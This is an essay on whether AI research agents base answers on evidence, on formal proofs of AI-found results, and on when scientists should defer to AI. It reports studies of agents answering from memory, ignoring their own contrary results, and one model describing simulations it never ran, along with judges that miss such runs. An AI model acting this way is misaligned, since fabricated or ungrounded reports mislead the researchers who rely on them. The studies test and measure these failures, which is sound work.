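The small number of questions is a bigger limitation. The original benchmark has 193, but a single statistic could settle only 22 of them, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those because the original data did not support the official answer. They also tried four artificial genetics problems, where there was little to remember. When the evidence in these problems changed, the Claude models' answers changed with it about as consistently as their answers agreed across repeated runs on unchanged data, though few were accurate enough to pass. On one problem, Opus 5.5 estimated a difference of 1.87 and, after Zhang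 and Li swapped the two groups, −1.87. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40. The grader gave both answers zero, the same score it would give an agent that had ignored the swap.

### Why reading the log cannot settle it

Zhang and Li prove that no grader can be certain of grounding from runs on the original data alone, even if it reads the agent's whole log as well as its answer.

The proof uses two hypothetical agents. On the original tendon file, both run the same commands, see the same output, write the same explanation and answer PECAM1. They differ only on the reversed file, where one would switch to PAX7 and the other would not. A grader that sees only the original run receives the same material from both agents, so it must give them the same score, even though only one follows the evidence. Telling them apart requires changing the evidence and running them again.

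This rules out certainty, but logs can still be informative. An agent that never opened the file did not get its answer from that file. How much a grader learns from a log also depends on what the grader looks for. Zhang and Li asked AI judges to score runs on the reversed data, using the logs and the original answer key. A judge running on Opus 5.5 preferred a run that followed the evidence to one that ignored it only about 12% of the time. The figure rose to 83% when they told the judge that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer.

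### What agents do with evidence they have collected

Besides ignoring a data file, an agent can run its own experiment and then disregard the result. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in more than 25,000 runs across eight domains, including molecular simulation, circuit analysis and the identification of unknown compounds. They had a language model label each step in a sample of 626 logs as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or judgement, and mark how the steps were connected.

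The agent left evidence unused in 68% of the analysed logs and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra. It simulated the spectrum of its favoured candidate, an isopropyl ester, saw a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three, and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors. Kirgis and colleagues saw a similar reluctance to change course in their six-day research projects.

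The 68% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a log counts if the agent left any of the evidence it collected unused, even if it used all the rest. The rate was 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, and 35% for GPT-OSS-120B, so the measure may partly reflect how much evidence an agent collects.

The labelling is another weak point, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, labelled the logs. Three experts reviewed 25 of the logs and agreed with 95.7% of its labels, which is reassuring, though they checked existing labels rather than making their own. The appendix also gives inconsistent rates of revision after contrary evidence. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o are 41% and 21% in its table, but 4% and 1% in its text.

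All three models are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested whether models look for evidence against their own guesses, and found less confirmation bias in models that reason at greater length. The percentages from Ríos-García and colleagues are therefore a poor guide to today's best models, even if those models still make the same kinds of mistakes.

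Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested somewhat newer models in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* and could identify exactly where the models' reasoning failed. They built artificial organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block the activity of genes and observe the effects. It then had to name the fault and propose an intervention to restore the organism to health.

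Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. This is possible because changing a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without correcting it.

The models rarely reached a wrong diagnosis for lack of evidence. When more than one fault fitted the first observations but experiments could tell them apart, the seven models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions. They still reached the right diagnosis in only 30% of those sessions. Gogleva and colleagues then gave the models complete experimental records and two possible causes to choose between. The models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time when the records also listed what each cause predicted for each experiment, and 51% to 74% of the time when they didn't. They could find and interpret the decisive result, but had trouble working out what each possible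 cause predicted.

This helps to explain a much more favourable result. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared models with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. In one task, a model had to classify an invented protein from a series of measurements. The models updated their beliefs badly without step-by-step reasoning, but modern models came close to the exact answer when they used it. On a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it matched an ideal reasoner once it could execute code.

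Filbry and colleagues gave the models the exact probabilities that linked each type of protein to each measurement, while Gogleva's agents had to work out how their organisms behaved. So both studies suggest that models can weigh evidence well once they know what each hypothesis predicts. In real research, scientists usually have to work out those predictions as well.

### Five successes in a row

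A single correct answer is also weak evidence that the system will be right next time. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of succeeding on each attempt at a task, and the attempts are independent. The chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. A developer who reports the best of five attempts will therefore have a very different impression of the system from a laboratory that needs all five to work.

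*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that real attempts at a task are often not independent. A system could average 60% because it always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task would still be 60%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts, and it succeeded all 20 times on 47% of the tasks. If every attempt had been an independent 58% chance, 20 successes in a row would almost never have happened. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time. These were office workflows, so the numbers do not carry over to science, but scientific evaluations also need to report both how often a system succeeds and how consistently it succeeds on the same task.

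In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, the chance of correctly identifying unknown compounds on every attempt fell below 5% within four to six attempts. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.04 if it succeeds 60% of the time. The study tested 15 models for consistency, for robustness to changed conditions and for how well their confidence predicted their success. Recent gains in accuracy had brought only small improvements in these properties.

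Getting the same answer from a system five times does not show that it used the data. Zhang and Li's agents gave the same answer on almost every repeat of the original task, but a system that answers from memory should also be very consistent.

### Does it matter how the system got there?

Someone who only wants good answers may not care whether a system opened the file if it is right 95% of the time. Computational reliabilists similarly hold that a process with a good record can justify belief even if nobody can follow it.

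The reply works when conditions are stable and checks are quick, and Ríos-García and colleagues' own results support it. On routine workflows such as molecular simulation, the best agents scored almost perfectly when the instructions laid out the procedure, even though agents left evidence unused in 82% of the logs for this type of task. A laboratory that can test each suggestion in an afternoon has little reason to ask how the system arrived at it.

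A system that answers from memory can fail when conditions change. It does well as long as new data agree with what people already know, but a discovery is often a case in which they disagree. Suppose the heart-failure laboratory's system ignores the laboratory's data and names the best-known drug targets. It could do very well on a test of established targets. But if the laboratory's patients had a form of the disease with a different cause, the system would still name the same targets, and collecting the data would have been no use.

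An intervention can also work for the wrong reason. In Gogleva and colleagues' artificial organisms, a compensating change restored one organism's health, so the wrong diagnosis did it no harm at that moment. But someone with the wrong diagnosis is poorly placed to predict whether the change would keep working if another part of the network were altered.

Someone who judges systems by their outcomes can accept all this and ask for outcomes under changed conditions. Zhang and Li's edited files provide them. Their test doesn't look inside the agent or require a particular style of reasoning, so the disagreement is about which outcomes to measure.

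### Making agents answer to the evidence

The easiest remedy is to let agents say that they do not know. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. Credit for the unsupported answer fell from 77% to 31%. The option helped much less with reversed evidence, where the data do support an answer that the agent has to accept.

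Training may help too. *Failing to Falsify* reports that fine-tuning models to look for evidence against their guesses reduced confirmation bias and also made them better at correcting mistakes in mathematics. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes a trained agent that mostly changed its answers when the evidence changed. In one example, after the researchers removed the passage giving a museum founder's birthplace, the agent still named the founder but said the text did not give the birthplace. The agent did worse when an edit changed the scope of a claim.

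Other researchers impose a procedure on the agent. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found that agents trying to discover simple equations tended to settle on their first hypothesis, and that structured guidance improved their investigations. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) goes further with its hypothesis evolution protocol, a set of software tools that makes an agent keep a permanent record of what it believes and why.

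The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a starting probability and a reason for it. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence, which it must certify as sound. The software lets it mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can also refine or merge hypotheses, or shelve those it cannot test further. Nobody can delete an entry, so a human researcher can later trace every change.

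Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about why a computer model of atomic forces favours particular crystal structures. In one investigation, a textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The agent refined it, but the new version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and these failures redirected the search. In each investigation, the agent ended with a general rule and checked it by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

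On one of the questions, the researchers also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent, running each three times on GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its relevant steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. This comparison favours the protocol almost by design, because only the agent using the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. It shows that the two agents worked differently, but it doesn't show whether the protocol led to truer conclusions.

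The protocol also depends heavily on the agent using it. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran calculations and never attached the results to any of them. Even with GPT-5.5, no hypothesis that started above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have been right to rate those hypotheses highly, or may have tested them too gently.

They propose having automatic checks or an independent auditor certify the evidence instead of the agent. That would make the record more trustworthy, but Zhang and Li's proof applies to the registry as it does to any other log. An agent could fill in every entry correctly while working toward an answer it had chosen in advance. Someone would have to reverse the evidence and run the agent again to find out.

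## Does a machine-checked proof remove the need for trust?

How an AI system reached its answer matters much less in mathematics, because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem holds, even if the system guessed half the steps or took them from a textbook. A computer can now check those steps, so the performance argument is most likely to succeed in mathematics.

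### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language so precise that a computer can check every inference. Most of the recent AI proofs use one called Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author first needs a definition of "even": n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. Given the even numbers 2a and 2b, the author must then state that k = a + b works for their sum and cite the rule of arithmetic that makes 2a + 2b equal to 2(a + b).

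Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check is the same no matter who or what found the steps, so readers don't have to rely on the author's honesty or competence to judge whether the proof is valid.

Readers still rely on the kernel, which could have a bug. An author can also add an extra axiom (a statement assumed without proof), so careful readers have Lean list the axioms each theorem depends on. Checking the proof in a second proof assistant with a different kernel gives further protection. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used one such assistant, Isabelle/HOL, to check the AI-assisted counterexample on the day it was announced.

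Formal proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, discusses a short, well-known proof about randomised algorithms. One inequality in the proof fails for very short inputs, so a Lean version has to treat those separately. Another step, that a computer can do some simple operations on bits quickly enough, is so obvious that an earlier post giving the full proof left it out, but it is very complicated to formalise. AI can now do much of this work. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that OpenAI released a Lean proof alongside its ordinary proof about the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid dynamics.

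Anyone who has the file for a Lean proof and a powerful enough computer can rerun the check, and so become the person at the end of Hardwig's chain who has the evidence. Most people never will, so they still trust whoever reports that the proof passed, but a false report would be easy to expose.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how this works in practice. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "x or y or not z", each with three variables. The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible choices. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but according to the hypothesis, there is some fixed number c above zero such that every method needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the worst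 case.

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm that beats this limit. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time. Leaving out smaller factors, it is 2 raised to a power that grows like

n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the power eventually falls below cn for any c, and the hypothesis is false.

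OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper. Anthropic then released a separate refutation, also with a Lean proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof that is easier to follow but gives a somewhat slower algorithm. OpenAI also arranged for three specialists to verify and study its proof, including Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999.

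Fortnow had not checked the proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". His deference was reasonable because two companies had separately produced formal proofs and experts were already rewriting the argument. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem that OpenAI's model later proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he similarly presumes that the model's proof is correct because there is supposedly a Lean version, but says he will need time to digest it.

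### A valid proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. People have to judge whether that statement says what they mean. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might formalise it like this:

For every N, there are primes p and q, both greater than N, such that |p − q| ≤ 2.

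This doesn't require p and q to be different, which is easy to miss. Any prime above N can serve as both, since its difference from itself is 0. The statement therefore means only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago. Lean would accept a valid proof of this, but the proof would establish nothing about twin primes. Replacing the last condition with q = p + 2 fixes the mistake.

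A formal refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis leaves more room for such slips, because it has to define what an algorithm is and how to count its steps. A definition that let a machine do unlimited work in one step would make the result worthless. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien therefore read OpenAI's formal statement. He reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound on the running time than OpenAI's paper gives. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but readers have to rely on the ordinary written proof for the stronger one.

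Checking the translation into Lean is far less work than reading a whole proof. OpenAI had earlier released ten results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that the release lists twelve formal statements, with the axioms each one uses. A checker can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. But somebody still has to read them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warned that the Lean proofs alone did not show that the results meant what people took them to mean. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the staff who helped to formalise the proofs take responsibility for their correctness, so readers can hold them to account if a statement turns out to be wrong.

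Some AI proofs have no formal version. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Only some came with Lean proofs, as Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More*.

### A faster algorithm that is never faster in practice

Checking a proof also does not show whether the theorem matters. The fraction in OpenAI's running time shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, it equals 1 at n = 65,536, so there is no saving, and it is still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. On any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory, the new algorithm still tries every possibility. Szeider calculated from the paper's own settings that even the faster of its two versions stops doing so only above 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the individual conditions in a puzzle).

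Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The result still matters a great deal to theorists, because they had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their support, although the problems may still be hard. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, a related problem that asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, are as slow as before.

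An engineer and a theorist can accept the same proof and reasonably disagree about its importance, because they want different things from it.

### Understanding a proof that nobody wrote

Hexagon, the website that hosts Anthropic's paper, labels the paper's text as mainly AI-generated and adds "Human understanding: some parts". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a more extreme case. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code. Members of the Lean community independently compiled the code successfully, but at the time nobody had worked out why the argument works.

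Even before AI, a person could check a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours on a handwritten proof until he felt he had checked every step. His adviser then asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," he recalls in *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof. He also admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous theorems and trusted their authors and other readers. Those authors at least understood their arguments, whereas an AI system can produce a valid proof that no person understands.

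Terence Tao's work on the Jacobian conjecture shows how people can close that gap. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, which send each point in a space to another point. According to the conjecture, if such a map never merges points that are very close together, it never merges any two points. The counterexample found with Fable is a short formula in three variables. It sends three different points, including (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), and a brief calculation confirms that it satisfies the conjecture's condition. But the calculation doesn't explain why such a formula exists. More than a thousand coefficients have to cancel out, and Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this looks like "a massive miracle".

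Other mathematicians had already explained the example in geometric terms, and Tao rewrote the explanation using more elementary mathematics. It starts from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic:

- A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them could have been the original linear polynomial. So three different starting pairs give the same cubic, which is how the map merges distant points.
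- If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly. One can then still tell which root came from the linear polynomial, so the map does not merge nearby points.
- The starting pairs must also form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of the possible pairs and shows by calculation that, for a suitable slice, they do.

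The first two steps make the counterexample seem almost natural. Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for the third step, although the calculation proves it. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

This work gave mathematicians ideas they could try on other problems, which the formula alone had not, but it didn't make the counterexample any more valid. Tao used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so AI can help with this kind of work too.

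### Conferences and employers start testing for understanding

In January 2025, Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* predicted that proof checkers would let referees spend less time on correctness and more on whether a result deserves publication. By 2026, conference organisers also had to worry about whether authors understood their own papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to solve an important problem without understanding it or its field.

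Each author may be named on at most five submissions. The papers are public and carry their authors' names, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Under STOC's call for papers, every author must also be human and is responsible for the submission. One author must appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the main ideas. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

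The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 this time. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The limit of five did not keep submissions at their old level, though there might have been even more without it. The video is also an imperfect test, because an author can rehearse a talk that AI helped to organise and nobody asks questions during it.

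Some mathematicians and computer scientists want employers to use live tests. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works dated July 2026 or later, and any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of these works more thoroughly, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer interview. Fortnow worries that committees might otherwise reward good prompting and access to expensive models. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) also recommends talks, discussion and oral examination.

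Many young mathematicians doubt that there will be jobs for them. Three graduate students at MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 69.9% of those who answered thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months earlier, and 76.3% expected AI to make permanent posts harder to get. Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that about 77% felt less motivated to do research. Some had stopped discussing unfinished work in case a colleague used AI to solve the problem first.

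People chose whether to take part, so those most worried about AI may be overrepresented, and people who said they were less likely to stay may not actually leave. But if many leave, fewer people will be able to check formal statements and make sense of AI proofs.

### Why a laboratory cannot do the same

A Lean file contains everything its theorem depends on, but evidence about the natural or social world comes from measurements, samples and records outside the file, which may be wrong.

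A valid argument doesn't establish its conclusion if one of its assumptions is false. For example, one theorem says that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, then finding the largest group of points in a network that all link to one another takes exponential time. The hypothesis turned out to be false, so the theorem, though still valid, no longer gives any reason to think the problem is hard.

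The heart-failure laboratory's argument for a drug target has the same form. If the protein measurements are accurate, if no hidden cause affects both the protein and the disease, and if the patients resemble those who will take the drug, then blocking the protein should help. Lean could check that the conclusion follows from these assumptions and help verify the analysis software, but it could not detect that someone had swapped two trays of blood samples. Testing the assumptions requires experiments, which are slower than a proof checker and rarely settle a question completely.

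Social scientists also have to decide what they are measuring. In the twin prime example, everyone agrees on what the conjecture says, so the faulty version is easy to correct. A study of whether a policy reduces poverty needs a definition of poverty, and researchers can disagree about that even when nobody has made a mistake. A proof assistant could check what follows from each definition, but people would still have to decide which one to use.

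## When does a better track record justify deferring to an AI system?

Outside mathematics, scientists usually have no proof file to rerun, so the case for deferring to an AI system depends on its track record, or how often it has been right before. The argument from track records is older than AI. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used it to explain when people should follow an authority's directions, and the philosopher Linda Zagzebski later applied it to belief.

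### Why mixing in your own opinion can make you worse

Raz's example is an investor deciding whether to sell some shares. All she knows about her adviser is that he makes the right decision more often than she does. Raz thought the investor would do best to replace her judgement with his every time, and Keren explains why in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. If the investor treated his advice as one consideration among several and overruled him when her own opinion was strong enough, she would make fewer errors than she would alone, but overruling him would still leave her with more errors than he makes.

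Suppose an AI system answers one kind of yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, a scientist answers correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree about 230 times. The AI will be right in about 190 of those cases and the scientist in about 40. If she always follows the AI, she will be right about 950 times. If she keeps her own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right about 875 times.

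She could beat the AI if she could tell which 40 disagreements she had won. To do that, she would need to know something the AI had missed about those questions.

In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) concludes that people should believe an authority preemptively, letting its belief replace their own reasons. She mainly wanted to defend belief on the authority of other people and of institutions such as the Catholic Church, but she allows that even a GPS navigator can be authoritative for a driver. She adds that authority in its most interesting sense also involves trust between people, which a navigator cannot offer.

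Keren agrees that people should sometimes believe preemptively, but he doubts that Raz's argument shows it. The investor must either sell the shares or keep them, whereas someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the scientist suspended judgement whenever she and the AI disagreed, she would hold 10 false beliefs per 1,000 questions instead of 50, but also 190 fewer true ones. Zagzebski replies that an authority can suspend judgement too, and that people should follow it when it does. That reply works less well for an AI system that answers when it should not, as Zhang and Li's agents often did after the evidence had been deleted.

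Keren also objects that it isn't enough for a source to be better than the person asking. Ignorant Al knows that he will probably get a question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. This doesn't justify Al in believing what Sue says, because she will probably be wrong too. Likewise, an AI system that beats most people at a task almost everyone fails may be the best adviser available and still not be good enough to believe.

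### Can an AI system be an authority?

The philosopher Rico Hauswald thinks that some AI systems may be "artificial epistemic authorities", sources of knowledge that are in a better position to know than the people who consult them. On his functional view, authority depends on this superior position, so a source can have it without having beliefs of its own. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects this proposal for language models, arguing that a system that cannot take responsibility cannot be an epistemic authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy gives a system genuine expertise.

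The disagreement is partly about the word "authority". Someone who agrees with Mizrahi still has to decide what to believe when an accurate system gives an answer, and Raz's arithmetic applies whether or not the system is called an authority.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some systems could qualify as authorities and compares two ways of responding to them:

- AI preemptionism: within the system's domain, its output replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim.
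- The total evidence view: the output is a "contributory reason", which the user combines with those other reasons.

Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons, all older objections that he thinks are more serious for AI. The first is that authorities make mistakes and may not have considered everything the user knows. A system with an impressive record can make users assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

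People who defer completely can also get stuck with a bad authority. Human experts sometimes reveal that they are unreliable by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but Lange says that AI systems lack such warning signs. This is truer of an image classifier than of a current language model, which can express doubt and explain its answer, though neither is always a good guide to whether the answer is right.

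Finally, preemption requires users to give up their own grounds for a belief and may give them no new ones. A doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis may not know which features of the case most influenced it, and so can no longer explain why it is correct.

The first two objections are mostly about how people are likely to misuse preemption, but people could misuse the total evidence view in much the same way. The third is weaker than it looks because, as Grundmann points out in *Preemptive Authority*, preempted reasons do not disappear. The doctor still remembers the patient's symptoms but doesn't use them to decide whether the diagnosis is true.

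Lange's own rule is to defer by default, but to withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

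This is closer to preemption than the name "total evidence" suggests. In the example above, the scientist is less reliable than the AI and may have no new evidence, so none of the exceptions clearly applies. Under the rule she should defer, even though her own reasons still count under the definition. Lange doesn't say how much they should count.

### What the odds say when a scientist disagrees

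Assume that yes and no are equally likely before either answers. The AI, which is right 95% of the time, answers yes, and the scientist, who is right 80% of the time, answers no.

If the true answer is yes, the AI is right and the scientist is wrong, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. If the true answer is no, the AI is wrong and the scientist is right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The odds are therefore 19 to 4 in favour of yes, a probability of about 83%.

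The scientist should accept the AI's answer here on either view, but with different levels of confidence. If she lets the AI's answer replace her own opinion, she will be 95% confident in it. If she counts both, she will be 83% confident in the AI's answer when they disagree and about 99% confident when they agree.

The difference affects whether she should act on a yes. If the yes is 95% likely to be right, acting on it is worthwhile unless a mistake would do more than 19 times as much harm as a success would do good. At 83%, that limit drops to just under five times.

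Now suppose the scientist's answer of no comes from a laboratory test that is right 99% of the time, and the AI did not have the result. The AI's answer favours yes by 19 to 1, and the test favours no by 99 to 1. Together they give odds of 19 to 99 for yes, a chance of about 16%. She should reject the AI's answer, even though its track record has not changed.

This is Lange's exception for new evidence. He suggests that the user can also give the AI the missing information and ask again. That is often the best option, as long as the system bases its answers on the evidence it receives.

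These calculations assume that the scientist's answer adds information, which it may not. If she says no because she has read the same papers as the AI and understood them less well, counting her opinion may mean counting the same evidence twice. Grundmann's defence of preemption depends on this point. He argues that an expert has usually considered all the relevant evidence a layperson has and weighed it better. A layperson who adds that evidence again will move away from the expert's judgement, probably to a less rational one.

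Grundmann defends a restricted form of preemption, in which the expert's judgement replaces only the evidence the expert has already considered. It applies if the layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgement rests on matters outside the field, or that the same evidence would support several equally rational answers. The expert's judgement would not replace the result of the 99% test, so Grundmann and Lange would give the same advice in that case.

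They could still disagree about the scientist's 80% opinion. Grundmann's argument is convincing if the AI has weighed the shared evidence properly. But a system that is wrong 5% of the time may sometimes reason badly from complete evidence, as Gogleva and colleagues' agents did when they diagnosed artificial organisms. A second reader who makes different mistakes will catch some of these errors even without new evidence, so her disagreement should reduce confidence in the AI's answer.

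*To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (Lackey, 2016) argues that people should not always replace their own opinion with another's, or always add the two together. The odds support this, because a person should replace her opinion with the AI's answer only when her opinion adds no information to that answer. Otherwise, she should count both.

### When the answer sounds absurd

In a well-known objection to preemption, a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour. The patient should obviously refuse, but if the doctor's judgement has replaced all the patient's own reasons, it is unclear what grounds the patient has left for refusing.

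Grundmann answers that only reasons within the expert's field are preempted. A patient who can see that swallowing so many pills is physically impossible doesn't need medical knowledge to reject the advice. But he denies that sounding absurd is enough by itself to justify rejecting a claim, because true claims can sound absurd to people outside a field. For example, if someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator, the rope can sit about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round. Most people guess that the gap would be close to zero.

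Scientists who reject every surprising answer from an AI system will miss discoveries, because a discovery may look like a mistake at first. But accepting every such answer would mean accepting the worst errors too. An implausible answer is a good reason to look for evidence from another source, such as an experiment or a different method of analysis.

### A second AI system may add nothing

A laboratory might try to settle the disagreement by asking a second AI system that is also right 95% of the time. How much evidence its agreement adds depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If their errors are independent, two yes answers favour yes by 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. If the second system always gives the same answer as the first, the odds remain 19 to 1.

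The table gives the chance that the correct answer is yes when every AI system answers yes and the scientist answers no. In the "partly shared" column, the second system repeats the first one's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently.

| Basis of the scientist's "no" | One AI | Two AIs, independent errors | Two AIs, partly shared errors | Two AIs, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
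| Opinion that is right 80% of the time | 83% | 99% | 90% | 83% |
| New test that is right 99% of the time | 16% | 78% | 26% | 16% |

In the second row, the laboratory should accept the AI systems' answer if their errors are independent and reject it if the errors are identical. Even partial overlap makes rejection the better choice. Each system's accuracy is the same in every column, so a laboratory can't work out the right response from the two separate track records alone. It also needs to know how often the systems are wrong about the same questions.

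Bisht and colleagues got similar hypotheses from 12 leading models. This is a reason not to assume that the models' errors are independent, although it doesn't measure shared errors directly. Human experts who trained together can share errors too.

### Reliability without looking inside

Keren thinks that a person who believes something on authority must be justified in thinking that the authority has good reasons for it. This requirement is hard to apply to an AI system whose workings nobody can follow. According to computational reliabilism, by contrast, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even an opaque one. Durán and Formanek developed this view for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Pozzi apply it to AI more generally in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025).

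People who demand transparency want to justify a result by showing how the system produced it. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that predicted a low income for a man with $14,000 in capital gains, even though only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. A tool for inspecting the program showed that his marital status, relationship and education influenced the prediction most, rather than his ethnicity or country of origin.

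This information is useful, but Durán and Pozzi identify two problems with relying on it. First, the inspection tool is itself an algorithm and could be wrong or biased. Checking it with another tool raises the same question about that tool, so at some point people have to accept a tool without having inspected it. Second, knowing how a system reached an answer does not show that the answer is correct. A doctor could know that a program classified a mole as cancerous because it is asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres wide, and still not know whether the mole is cancerous.

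Computational reliabilists look for other evidence, which Durán and Pozzi sort into three kinds of reliability indicator:

- Technical performance: how well developers collected the data, built the system and tested it, including whether the tests suit its purpose.
- Scientific practice: how the system uses established theories, principles and findings.
- Acceptance through debate: whether scientists and others have examined, criticised and tried to replicate its results.

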